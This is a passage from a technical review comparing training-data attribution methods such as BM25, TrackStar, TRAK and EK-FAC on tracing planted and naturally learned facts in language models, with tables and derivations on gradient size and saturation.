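Jiao and colleagues attribute this to the shared wording in FTRACE, which they argue makes the benchmark unfair to attribution methods. They altered the answers to break this overlap. They also found that retraining without the top-ranked examples reduced accuracy on real facts more when LESS had chosen the examples than when BM25 had, even though LESS had a much lower MRR.

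Word overlap is a good explanation for BM25's lead on real facts but a poor one for the gap between planted and real facts. If it were the main cause of the gap, BM25 should score much higher on real facts than on planted ones, while the gradient methods should score about the same on both. But from planted to real facts, BM25's MRR fell by 0.09 on Pythia and rose by only 0.11 and 0.02 on the two Llama models, while the gradient methods' scores fell sharply. BM25's advantage can't have lowered those scores, because each method's MRR depends only on its own rankings.

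BM25's recall fits the researchers' account better. Its top 50 included 24% to 31% of the supporting examples for altered facts and 78% to 87% for real ones. But this difference exaggerates the effect, because an average altered query has roughly 62 supporting examples, which can't all fit in a top 50.

The researchers also suggest that attribution methods struggle to tell supporting examples from distractors with a similar meaning. That could lower gradient scores on real facts, but it would be a weakness of the methods that matters in practice, because real training data is full of such distractors.

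It is also unclear whether altering the answers caused the low word overlap. A query about Ferrero and a training example about cheese share few words mainly because they are about different things. A benchmark with true answers could also have low overlap if it tested facts that the training set doesn't state.

### Are altered facts too easy?

The opposite interpretation is that the scores on real facts are more typical and the altered facts inflate the gradient methods' scores. An altered example contradicts what the model expects, so it should produce a large gradient. All the examples of one substitution also train the model towards the same wrong word, which is the query's answer, so a method might score well just by matching that word.

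A baseline that looked only at the answer would test this, as it did in the 2022 benchmark, but Jiao and colleagues don't report one. It probably wouldn't be perfect, because Canada replaced both Australia and Italy, and "goaltender" and "quarterback" replaced each other, so some training examples with the answer "quarterback" are altered and others are true. Representation similarity scores high without using gradients, which suggests that altered facts are easy for more than just gradient methods.

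Later results on invented facts complicate both readings. Yu and colleagues found that the gradient dot product and EK-FAC can reach a recall of at least 0.99 on made-up functions that return fixed values. On 25 made-up rules for sorting vehicles, no attribution method got above 0.3, while BM25 scored 1.00. So planted facts aren't always easy for gradient methods, and BM25 can beat them on planted facts by as wide a margin as on real facts. DATE-LM's substitutions are also a kind of rule, yet most gradient methods traced them successfully, so the difference between learning a rule and learning a fact doesn't explain the pattern either.

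## What happens when the facts were learned in pretraining and the whole corpus is searched?

In the two benchmarks described so far, the model learns the facts in fine-tuning, and the methods rank at most a few thousand examples per query. A developer who wants to know where a finished model learned a fact has a harder job, because the model probably learned it in pretraining and the source could be anywhere in the corpus. Chang and colleagues tested this case by pretraining models on C4 and ranking all of its 365 million passages for each of 5,415 real facts. BM25 reached an MRR of 0.687, and TrackStar, their own curvature-corrected method, reached 0.338.

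### The models and the facts

The three models have 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each was trained on two passes through English C4, a corpus of 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers wrote a prompt for each of 97 T-REx relations, for example "Carleton College is located in the following country:". The models correctly answered 16.3%, 28.0% and 32.4% of 1.2 million facts, respectively.

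The researchers sampled the 5,415 test facts to cover rare and common facts about evenly. For each fact, they counted the C4 passages that mention both of its entities. They sorted the facts by this count into six groups, from 1 to 10 passages up to 100,000 to a million, and drew up to 1,000 facts from each. The group with the most common facts yielded only 415. They also limited the number of facts that all three models got wrong.

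The 8B model answers about 71% of this sample correctly. For the other 1,592 facts, the methods still had to trace the correct answer rather than the one the model gave. It's doubtful that the model learned those facts, but they hardly affect the result. In the T-REx test described below, TrackStar's MRR was 0.358 on the facts the model got right and 0.379 on the others.

TrackStar can search the whole corpus because it compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers. The stored gradients for C4 take up 87 terabytes, but TrackStar computes them only once. Each new query then requires computing one more gradient and comparing it with every stored one. The 8B model's scores were still rising with the amount of numbers stored per passage when storage ran out, so a larger index would probably have raised them a little.

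### Deciding which passages state a fact

The researchers tested each method on 19.6 million labeled T-REx sentences and, separately, on C4, the model's entire training corpus, which has no labels.

For C4 they used an entailment model, an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 that judges whether one text implies another. They split each retrieved passage into sentences and moved a three-sentence window along it. The model scored how strongly each window implied the fact, and the passage counted as supporting if any window scored at least 0.5.

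To measure the error rate, annotators read 100 passages that the model had accepted and 100 that it had rejected, without knowing which were which. The false positive rate was 13% and the false negative rate 11%. Slightly over half of the mistakes were borderline cases, where a passage suggests the fact without strictly implying it.

Errors of this size would shrink the difference between any two methods by about a quarter if the two rates were the same for every method. A method with a share $s$ of accepted passages would then have a true share of about $0.87s + 0.11(1-s)$, or $0.11 + 0.76s$. But the rates may differ between methods. Passages that mention both entities together are probably the easiest to accept by mistake, and BM25 finds many of them.

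### Scores in the two full pools

The comparison also includes Gecko, a separate Google model that turns texts into vectors so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. Like BM25, Gecko gives the same ranking whichever language model is under study. Recall@10 here is the share of facts with at least one supporting passage in the top ten.

| Method | T-REx, MRR | T-REx, Recall@10 | C4, MRR | C4, Recall@10 |
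|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | 0.687 | 0.845 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.794 | 0.636 | 0.826 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | 0.338 | 0.515 |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.001 | – | – |

For just over half of the facts, TrackStar ranked a supporting passage in its top ten out of 365 million candidates. That is impressive for a method that gets all its information about what passages mean from the model's gradients. But text search did much better, and its lead in MRR was larger on C4 than on T-REx.

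The researchers counted a T-REx sentence as supporting a fact if it came from an abstract linked to that fact and contained a name for each entity. Without this rule they would have missed many true sources, but they acknowledge that it slightly favours lexical methods, which match words. The rule can't be the main reason BM25 beats TrackStar, because C4's labels don't depend on it and BM25's lead is larger there, at 0.35 compared with 0.23 on T-REx.

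BM25 probably did better on C4, despite the much larger pool, because a fact may have hundreds of supporting passages there, compared with an average of 2.5 supporting sentences in T-REx. More supporting passages give every method more chances to rank one near the top. TrackStar's recall still rose by only 0.02, and its MRR fell by 0.03.

Query wording affects TrackStar more than it affects BM25. On T-REx, the researchers also tried shorter prompts ("was born in" instead of "was born in the city of:") and prompts in which the entity doesn't come first ("The birthplace of ... is"). TrackStar's MRR fell from 0.365 to 0.331 with the shorter prompts and to 0.299 with the reordered ones, while BM25's stayed between 0.592 and 0.617.

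TrackStar's results can be useful even when its MRR is low. On C4, one extra training step on its passages raised the probability of the right answer about two and a half times as much as a step on BM25's passages. On T-REx, a step on its passages raised that probability more than a step on the labelled sentences did.

### How TRAK fell from 0.401 to 0.001

Earlier fact-tracing studies ranked each query's supporting sentences against about 300 distractors. When Chang and colleagues replicated that setup, TRAK reached an MRR of 0.401, similar to the result Park and colleagues published. Its MRR fell to 0.001 when the search covered all 19.6 million sentences.

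A supporting sentence can rank near the top of a small pool but far down in the full one. Suppose a random distractor has probability $p$ of outscoring the best supporting sentence. In a pool of $N$ distractors, about $pN$ will rank above it. If $p$ is one in 200, about 1.5 of 300 distractors rank above the supporting sentence, so it comes second or third. With the same $p$, about 98,000 sentences rank above it in the full pool. To keep it in second or third place there, $p$ would have to be about one in 13 million.

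The real drop in accuracy from searching a larger pool should be smaller than this, because most of the 300 distractors in the small pools resembled the query or shared its answer, and a typical sentence in the full pool is easier to reject. TRAK did poorly because some sentences score highly for reasons unrelated to the query. The researchers attribute most of the drop to two features of the method.

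The first is that TRAK, like the gradient dot product, doesn't scale gradients to unit length.

The second concerns how TRAK measures the effect of each word. Where other methods use the gradient of the loss, TRAK uses the gradient of the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is now the probability that the model gave to the correct word. The two are related by

$$\nabla L = -(1-p)\,\nabla \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

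When the model predicts a word almost perfectly, $1-p$ is close to zero and cancels the word's log-odds gradient, which can be large. The recommended version of TRAK uses one average value of $1-p$ for the whole passage, so these words can dominate the sum when they should contribute almost nothing. When the researchers used a separate value for each word, the MRR rose from 0.001 to 0.122.

If the answer is a single word, as in a classification task, the average and the word-by-word factor are the same, so the fault wouldn't show. It is also harder to see in a small pool, because few of the 300 distractors happen to have an extreme gradient. The result shows that an MRR of 0.4 against 300 distractors is almost no guide to how a method will do against millions, and DATE-LM's pools are much closer to the small setting. It doesn't show that gradient methods in general fail on larger pools, since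 TrackStar reached 0.365 on the same sentences.

### Common facts and rare facts

The researchers grouped facts by how many C4 passages mention both entities, then sorted TrackStar's top ten passages by their relation to the fact. For facts with 100 to 1,000 such passages, close to 40% of the retrieved passages stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched one of the entities' names. The share that stated the fact was lower for rarer facts and fell again for facts with more than 10,000 such passages.

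Part of the shortfall for rare facts is unavoidable. If only four passages in C4 mention both entities, the top ten can hardly contain more than four that state the fact. For Alemayehu Shumye, who died in Addis Ababa, TrackStar's first result is about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Its second is a comment on an Alemayehu Eshete song with Addis Ababa in its title. Both results match his first name, and the model may likewise have guessed the city from that name.

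The drop for the most common facts is harder to explain, because thousands of passages were available to fill the top ten results. Chang and colleagues suggest two causes. One is noise in T-REx, which contains facts such as "City is located in the following country: United States", where the software mistook a common noun for a name. The other is saturation. The 8B model correctly outputs that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, but TrackStar's first result is about a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. The model had probably learned early in training that Munich is in Germany.

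The mix of these groups also affects the overall averages. The two groups with the most common facts supply 1,415 of the 5,415 queries, about a quarter, which is probably far more than their share of all facts. A sample with fewer very common facts would probably give TrackStar a somewhat different score, but there is no sign in the breakdown that TrackStar would catch up with BM25.

### Do larger models make tracing easier?

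TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and continued to rise during pretraining. The researchers think that more capable models rely more on text that states a fact and less on loose associations. If so, gradient methods might score higher on today's models, which are far larger than the ones they tested.

An earlier study suggests the opposite. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a search of 2.5 billion randomly chosen pretraining tokens for the documents that most influenced a model's answers. For factual questions, the top 500 documents included the answer 55% of the time with a 7-billion-parameter model, but only 30% of the time with a 35-billion-parameter one.

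The two results may not conflict, since they use different measures and the second comes from a small random sample of the training text, which may by chance leave out a given fact's sources. But there is no firm basis for assuming that the rise from 154 million to 8 billion parameters continues in larger models.

The full training data of larger models can be searched, but only for matching text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its whole training set, which for one 32-billion-parameter model is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, almost thirty times the size of C4. A search takes about 4.5 seconds. Storing gradients for the same documents would take about 750 terabytes at TrackStar's rate of 87 terabytes per 365 million passages. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes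 of the output, or even as supporting evidence for it.

### Other studies of facts from pretraining

In the C4 test, as in most others, nobody had checked whether the supporting passages taught the model anything. Sindlinger and colleagues fixed this by scoring attribution methods only on the facts the model lost in their retraining experiment, 261 from Wikipedia and 52 from openly licensed text.

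For each fact, the candidate pool held 5 million random sentences plus all the sentences the researchers had filtered out for that fact. A result counted as correct if it mentioned both entities. The best gradient method's top ten results were correct 26% of the time on Wikipedia and 35% on the other corpus, though the test covered only 52 facts.

This rule is looser than the one for C4, because a sentence can mention two entities without stating how they are related. Searching the pool is also easier than searching all of Wikipedia, which came to 4.8 billion tokens, or about 190 million sentences at 25 tokens each. The sample therefore contains perhaps one in forty of the distractors in a full search. To rank the sentences, the researchers subtracted the score for a wrong answer from the score for the right one, which uses information that is unavailable in practice. Ranking by the score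 for the right answer alone gave similar results for facts.

Sindlinger and colleagues also looked at what the methods found instead. With K-FAC, a simpler form of EK-FAC, 66% of the top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. About a fifth were fragments with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to the scaling to unit length, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short sentence. On C4, leaving out that scaling moved long irrelevant passages to the top instead.

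In the retraining test, removing the filtered sentences made the model lose these particular facts, but most of the sentences that K-FAC ranked highest did not mention both entities. A sentence that mentions only "Paris" might still have helped the model complete "the capital of France is" by making the word more likely in general.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, also searched a whole corpus, though a small one of 230 million Wikipedia tokens. They had a GPT-2-type model write sentences about 25 subjects and traced these back to its training text. Because they had no labels for what the sentences were based on, they measured how much one training step on a method's top ten results changed each sentence's probability. TrackStar's results changed it by 8.9%, about the same as ten random passages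 (8.8%), while BM25's changed it by 57%.

This contradicts the finding on C4 that TrackStar's passages affect the model more than BM25's, but the setups differ a lot. Berdoz and colleagues used a far smaller model, traced whole sentences instead of short answers, left out TrackStar's adjustment for the type of query, and counted changes in either direction.

### The missing planted half

The C4 study has no planted facts, so comparing planted with natural facts means comparing it with other studies, which differ in almost every other way too. For example, the gradient cosine scored between 0.84 and 0.97 on DATE-LM's altered facts, while a version that also corrects for typical gradient size scored 0.252 on C4. But C4 is more than 60,000 times as large as the set of altered facts, the models learned the facts at different stages of training, and an altered fact had about 62 supporting examples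 that mostly ended in the same word. We can't tell how much each of these differences contributes to the gap in scores.

A study that planted facts in pretraining, then traced both planted and naturally learned facts in the same model, would avoid most of these problems. None appears to have been published, although some of the parts exist. *Hubble* (2025) is a set of models whose pretraining data includes passages, paraphrases and test questions that the researchers inserted. The models perform about as well as other open models of their size, so the insertions don't seem to have harmed them much. The evaluations measure how much of the inserted text the models memorised, not whether attribution methods can find it.

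Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) come closer to a tracing test in *DataDignity*. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about things that don't exist, and continued the pretraining of nine public models on these articles and reworded versions of them. They then asked the models questions about the articles and tried to trace each answer to its source. The training text also included decoys, which were copies of an article with the relevant facts deleted or changed.

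On the planted facts, the strongest of eleven text-search methods found a source in its top ten for 37.3% of the queries, averaged over all models and question styles. Gecko, also a text-search method, reached 82.6% on the real facts in C4, with the same definition of recall and a far larger pool. The planted facts were harder in this comparison mainly because Li and colleagues deliberately disguised the question in four of the five question styles, for instance by replacing many of its words or burying it in filler text. A ranking model that they trained on labelled examples reached 52.2%, but they tested no gradient-based influence method and no real facts.

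## Which methods lose most on natural facts, and which least?

BM25 loses least when a test moves from planted to natural facts, and gradient scores that depend on gradient size lose most. On the two 1B models that Jiao and colleagues tested, BM25 lost no MRR on average, and representation similarity lost about 0.4. The gradient cosine and LESS, which ignore gradient size, lost about 0.5, while the gradient dot product, DataInf and EK-FAC, which depend on it, lost about 0.7.

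The table gives each method's MRR on planted facts minus its MRR on natural facts, so a negative number means the method did better on natural facts. The mT5 column gives results for the fine-tuned model in the 2022 benchmark by Akyürek and colleagues, with MRR on a scale from 0 to 1. Their version of TracIn shares a row with LESS, which works in nearly the same way.

| Method | mT5-base | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
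|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.11 | −0.02 |
| Representation similarity | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gradient cosine | – | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| LESS (TracIn for mT5) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| EK-FAC | – | 0.57 | 0.80 | – |
| DataInf | – | 0.64 | 0.75 | – |
| Gradient dot product | – | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

BM25's changes in accuracy go in both directions and are small enough to be noise. Representation similarity is the least predictable method, losing less than the cosine-based gradient methods on three of the four models but more on Pythia. Gradient cosine's losses are much steadier across models.

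### Floors and an outlier

A method that scores low on altered facts can lose only a little on natural ones. On the 8B model, the gradient dot product has the smallest loss of any gradient method, 0.29, but only because it scored just 0.303 on the altered facts. On natural facts it scored 0.010, about what a random ordering would score.

Comparing methods by the share of their planted score that they keep on natural facts avoids this problem. The dot product kept 14% on Pythia, 4% on Llama-3.2-1B and 3% on the 8B model, while the gradient cosine kept 42%, 32% and 48%. EK-FAC looks less bad by share than by absolute loss. Its loss of 0.80 on Llama-3.2-1B is the largest of any method on either 1B model, partly because it had the best planted score there. It kept 9% of that score, which is poor but about twice what the dot product and DataInf kept.

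The other doubtful figure is the 0.98 drop for LESS on the 8B model, where its MRR fell from 0.991 to 0.010. Gradient cosine, a closely related method, kept almost half its score on the same queries. The 0.010 is also identical to the dot product's entry in the same results, which could be a copying error.

Two other results from the same model bear on this, and they don't agree:

- After Jiao and colleagues removed the top ten examples chosen by LESS and retrained, the model answered 29% of the real facts correctly, compared with 39% when BM25 had chosen the examples. A method that ranked examples at random could hardly have done that.
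- LESS had a Recall@50 of 0.036, against 0.257 for the gradient cosine. A misprinted MRR would not explain such low recall.

Someone would need to rerun the test to settle the matter. Without this entry, the losses for LESS and TracIn are all between 0.49 and 0.51.

### Why gradient size does so much damage

The dot product of the query's gradient and a document's gradient is the product of their two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The query's gradient is the same for every document, so the dot product ranks documents by

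$$\|\nabla L(z)\| \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. Suppose that a supporting document has a cosine of 0.5 with the query. An irrelevant document with a gradient ten times as long will outrank it with any cosine above 0.05.

Long documents often have large gradients, because a document's gradient is usually the sum of its tokens' gradients. Chang and colleagues searched passages of up to 2,048 tokens. If the tokens' gradients pointed in unrelated directions, the size of their sum would grow with the square root of the number of tokens, so a full-length passage would have a gradient about nine times as large as a 25-token sentence. Repetitive text can have an even larger gradient, because the gradients of repeated phrases point the same way and add up. Unusual text also has large gradients, because the model predicts it badly.

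The same documents probably come up for every query because test queries resemble each other. Large gradients alone don't explain it, since a large gradient could equally well point away from a query and push the document to the bottom. But prompts built from one template, such as "is located in the following country:", produce gradients with a large common component, and a document with a large gradient in that direction will rank high for all of them. Chang and colleagues found that the top results tended to imitate the template even after an ordinary curvature correction. They then estimated the curvature partly from the queries, which shrinks the common component, and this raised the MRR on T-REx from 0.295 to 0.365.

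Curvature correction alone can't adjust for differences in gradient length. It multiplies every document's gradient by the same matrix, so a gradient ten times as long still gets a score ten times as high. EK-FAC and DataInf therefore belong with the dot product here, despite their more elaborate theory.

DataInf is closer to the dot product than its name suggests. For a single training example with gradient $g$, and a small constant $\lambda$ that makes the matrix invertible, the inverse is

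$$(gg^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(I - \frac{gg^\top}{\lambda + \|g\|^2}\right)$$

DataInf averages these inverses over the training examples. Each inverse differs from a multiple of the identity matrix $I$ in only one direction, so unless most gradients point the same way, applying the average does little more than rescale the dot product. Consistent with this, DataInf's MRR was within 0.02 of the dot product's for both kinds of fact on both 1B models.

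### What scaling to unit length does

The best evidence that gradient size is the cause comes from experiments that change only the scaling. Using their 8B model and all 19.6 million T-REx sentences, Chang and colleagues got an MRR of 0.064 from the dot product and 0.266 after scaling each gradient to unit length. Adding curvature correction, rescaling by the typical size of each parameter's gradient, or both raised the MRR only to between 0.290 and 0.300.

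The effect was even larger on C4, from 0.003 to 0.252. One would expect this if document length is a main cause, because C4 mixes short passages with very long ones, while every T-REx candidate is a single sentence.

When Akyürek and colleagues removed the scaling from TracIn, MRR fell by 33 points with pretraining checkpoints but by only 3.4 points with fine-tuning checkpoints, which is less than the spread between their samples. They don't explain the difference. Document length probably mattered less than it did on C4, because their candidates were sentences with one short blank to fill and they averaged the loss over the words of the answer.

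Chang and colleagues took a training step on each method's top results and measured how much it raised the probability of the right answer. On T-REx, the dot product's results raised it about half as much as the cosine's, and on C4 about a fiftieth as much. The large gradients were mostly noise for these facts, which counts against the objection that scaling throws away true influence because a long document may really change the model more than a short one.

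Scaling gradients to unit length only partly solves the problem. When the 8B model wrongly gave English as the language of *Présent*, one of TrackStar's top results was a web page that repeated a notice that an entry was available only in English and other languages. TrackStar scales its gradients, but a page that keeps repeating one word still has a gradient that points almost entirely towards that word. Scaling can also favour very short fragments, as the deletion experiment on Wikipedia showed.

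The benefit of normalizing gradients also seems to depend on the task. Park and colleagues tested gradient methods on image classifiers and a sentence-pair task, measuring how well the scores predicted the results of retraining on random parts of the data. The cosine version of TracIn, which normalizes gradients, did about as well as the dot-product version. Curvature correction mattered far more, and removing it cut TRAK's score on a two-class image task from 0.50 to 0.06. A method tuned on such tasks could therefore lack normalization, the feature that matters most for searching text.

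### The same method in two papers

Park and colleagues report an MRR of 0.09 for TracIn on the same natural facts where the original study reported 0.49 or 0.62, depending on the checkpoints. This difference of 0.40 to 0.53 is about as large as TracIn's drop from planted to natural facts in the original study.

The test itself can't be the reason. BM25 doesn't depend on the model, and it scored 0.77 in one paper and 0.776 in the other, so the queries and pools must have been about equally hard. Park and colleagues put the mismatch down to the models, since they used mT5-small, with 300 million parameters, instead of mT5-base, with 580 million. But the two versions of TracIn probably also differed in several other ways:

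- **Scaling.** The original used the cosine. Park and colleagues describe their TracIn as a plain dot product, at least for their other experiments, and don't restate its settings for fact tracing.
- **Layers.** The original used only the embedding layer, which had done best in a comparison of layers. The later description mentions no such selection.
- **Optimiser.** The original rescaled gradients as the optimiser had done in training. Without this, its MRR fell by 4 points with fine-tuning checkpoints and 7 with pretraining checkpoints.
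- **Compression.** The original used full gradients, while Park and colleagues compressed them to between 500 and 1,000 numbers by random projection.

Compressing gradients to $k$ numbers adds a random error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$ to the cosine of two gradients, or 0.03 to 0.045 here. TrackStar uses 65,536 numbers, which reduces the error to 0.004. In a dot product the error is also multiplied by the lengths of the gradients, so the documents with the largest gradients get the largest random errors, and some will rank at the top by chance. Averaging over several models, as Park and colleagues did, reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

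No experiment has measured how much each difference contributed. The missing scaling, the most obvious possible cause, lowered performance by only 3.4 points with fine-tuning checkpoints in the original study, so it can't explain the drop to 0.09 unless it interacts with the other changes.

Even small implementation details can affect accuracy. When Akyürek and colleagues included the end-of-output marker when computing gradients, TracIn's MRR fell by 25 points with pretraining checkpoints and rose by 5.5 points with fine-tuning checkpoints. They attribute the fall to mT5's pretraining, which trained the model to fill several blanks in a row, so it gave a low probability to the output ending after one answer.

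All this makes comparisons between gradient methods fragile. Park and colleagues found that TRAK scored 0.42 and far outperformed TracIn, but the original TracIn scored above 0.42 on a larger model.

### Do rankings on planted facts carry over?

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. For $n$ methods without ties,

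$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks. On Pythia, for example, the squared differences add up to 20 for seven methods, which gives 0.64. The table shows the correlation for each model, computed from the published scores with tied methods sharing a rank. It also shows what would happen to someone who picked the best method on planted facts. The last column is the MRR that this choice would give up on natural facts, compared with the best method there, which was always BM25.

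| Model | Methods | Rank correlation | Best on planted facts | Its place on natural facts | MRR given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT5-base | 3 | −1.00 | TracIn | 3rd | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B | 7 | 0.64 | Gradient cosine | 2nd | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 | −0.45 | EK-FAC | 5th | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | −0.21 | LESS | Joint last | 0.84 |

A method's rank on planted facts doesn't predict its rank on natural ones. The rank correlation averages almost zero over the three models from DATE-LM, and the best method on planted facts was never the best on natural facts. With seven methods, a correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, and none does. Even Pythia's 0.64 is partly luck, since five of its seven methods scored within 0.007 of each other on altered facts and could easily have ranked in a different order. The 8B correlation also depends on the doubtful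 LESS entry, and without that entry it is 0.20, from only four methods.

Much of the disagreement between the planted and natural rankings comes from BM25, which is in the middle or at the bottom on planted facts but at the top on natural ones. Among the five gradient methods alone, the correlation is 0.70 on Pythia and 0.56 on Llama-3.2-1B. That agreement comes mainly from the gradient cosine and LESS, which beat the dot product and DataInf on both kinds of fact.

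So planted facts may help rule out methods that are sensitive to gradient size, but they can badly understate how much that sensitivity hurts accuracy on natural facts. On the two 1B models, gradient cosine beat the dot product by only 0.07 and 0.05 on altered facts, but by 0.24 and 0.23 on real ones. A plausible reason is that altered examples have large gradients, which would help a size-sensitive score on planted facts but not on natural ones.

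## Why do gradient methods do worse on natural facts?

Sensitivity to gradient size explains why some gradient methods lose more than others, but even the methods that ignore size lose about 0.5 in MRR on natural facts. Besides saturation and redundancy, which Akyürek and colleagues suggested, researchers have proposed three causes:

- look-alike documents: distractors resemble the query so closely that a method ranks them first
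- dilution: only a few words in a long document carry the fact, and the document's score averages them with hundreds that don't
- indirect support: some documents make the answer more likely without stating the fact

Yu and colleagues tested most of these on invented facts with their Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT). They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on many versions of a training set, varying one property at a time. TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 when they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, and it fell to about 0 when they added look-alike documents.

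### The two tasks

In the function task, each fact is a made-up function that returns one made-up value for every number. For example, f2 always returns v2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training documents, which are 109 to 170 words long and come in seven genres, such as tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The query "The output of f2(67) is" uses a phrasing and an input that don't appear in any document about f2.

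In the rule task, the model learns which of two queues, Cedar or Birch, an item goes to. Each item has four yes-or-no properties, and only one determines the queue. For example, luggage with a red strap goes to Birch, whether or not it is torn, heavy or locked. Each document lists eight worked cases and states the rule. The query describes an item with a new noun and a new combination of properties, so the model has to apply the rule to answer it.

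The main experiments use 50 facts, with three fine-tuned models for each setting. The models learned the functions perfectly from five documents per function and got 89% right with one. On the rules, accuracy rose from 69% with three documents per rule to 96% with fifty.

### From one document per fact to fifty

The score is Recall@N, where N is the number of supporting documents per fact. A random ordering would score 0.02 at every N. The table shows results on the function task without look-alikes.

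| Method | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRAK, 4,000 numbers per document | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, 126,976 numbers per document | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
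| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Representation similarity | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

BM25 is perfect because each function's symbol appears in that function's documents and in no others. Real names are rarely so distinctive.

TRAK's formula predicts that redundancy will lower its scores. Suppose that N documents all have the same gradient, of length 1, and that it matches the query's. Leaving aside a weight that TRAK applies at the end, each document then scores

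$$\frac{1}{N+\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant. A document that scores about 1 as the only source scores about 0.02 as one of fifty. As an estimate of influence this is correct, because deleting one of fifty copies would hardly change the model. But small scores are easier to lose among the random errors in the scores of the other 2,450 documents. Compression adds to those errors, which is probably why TRAK did so much better when it kept 126,976 numbers per document.

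The redundancy experiment also changed how many times a model saw each document and how many candidate documents there were. Yu and colleagues trained almost every model for about 1,000 steps, so that it saw each fact about 200 times. The model therefore saw each document about 200 times when there was one per fact and about four times when there were fifty. The candidate pool grew from 50 documents to 2,500.

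These side effects could account for much of EK-FAC's decline. Yu and colleagues doubled the number of facts from 50 to 100, which doubled the pool and halved the number of passes, but kept ten documents per fact. EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.67 to 0.22, more than it lost between N = 1 and N = 50. TRAK's recall fell much less, from 0.24 to 0.16, so redundancy itself is a better explanation for TRAK's decline as N grows.

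The other gradient methods failed even at N = 1, where there is no redundancy and no look-alikes. The best of them, TrackStar, scored 0.22, although the CATT version lacks TrackStar's optimiser rescaling and query-based curvature estimate. Redundancy therefore can't explain these scores, and the most likely cause is saturation.

### How saturation removes the signal

TRAK's collapse on the full T-REx pool involved the relation between the gradients of the ordinary cross-entropy loss and of the log-odds. The relation follows from differentiating the loss, $L = -\log p$, and the negative log-odds, $M = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token:

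$$\nabla L = -\frac{1}{p}\nabla p$$

$$\nabla M = -\frac{1}{p}\nabla p - \frac{1}{1-p}\nabla p = -\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\nabla p$$

and therefore

$$\nabla L = (1-p)\,\nabla M$$

The cross-entropy gradient points in the same direction as the log-odds gradient, but its length is multiplied by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the token. With respect to the model's raw output scores, the length of the log-odds gradient is always between 1 and about 1.41, however confident the model is. For a token predicted with $p = 0.99$, the cross-entropy gradient is 100 times shorter, so its length is at most 0.014.

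The query and the documents each contribute such factors, but only the documents' factors can change the ranking. For a query with a one-token answer, the gradient dot product is

$$\text{score}(d) = (1-p_q)\sum_t (1-p_t)\,s_t$$

where $p_q$ is the probability of the query's answer, $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ in document $d$, and $s_t$ is what that token would score if both gradients came from the log-odds. The factor $1-p_q$ is the same for every document. If the model is 99% sure of its answer, every score shrinks to a hundredth and the order stays the same. The factors $1-p_t$ differ from token to token, so they determine which parts of a document count.

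Suppose an invented document has 240 tokens, and the model has memorised the ten that state the fact. The other 230 have small scores that are as likely to be positive as negative.

| | Ten telling tokens, p = 0.99 | 230 other tokens, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds score of each token | 1 | +0.1 or −0.1 |
| Typical size of the total, log-odds | 10 | 1.5 |
| Typical size of the total, cross-entropy | 0.1 | 0.76 |

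The evidence is more than six times as large as the noise with log-odds but about an eighth as large with cross-entropy, which leaves the document's rank mostly to chance.

### What this means for the original saturation hypothesis

Akyürek and colleagues blamed the near-zero gradient of a query that the model can already answer. But shrinking the query's gradient without changing its direction multiplies every document's score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. The query's saturation can therefore affect the ranking only if its gradient rounds to zero or its answer has several tokens with different probabilities.

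Saturation of the training examples shouldn't matter much in their benchmark either. Only the blanked-out words count towards the loss, so if the blank is a single token, one factor $1-p$ scales the example's whole gradient, and the cosine in their version of TracIn cancels it. Saturation could only be a problem for examples with longer answers.

Another version of the hypothesis is still possible. Fine-tuning may have taught the model little about facts it already partly knew, so the labelled sentences gave a gradient method little signal to find.

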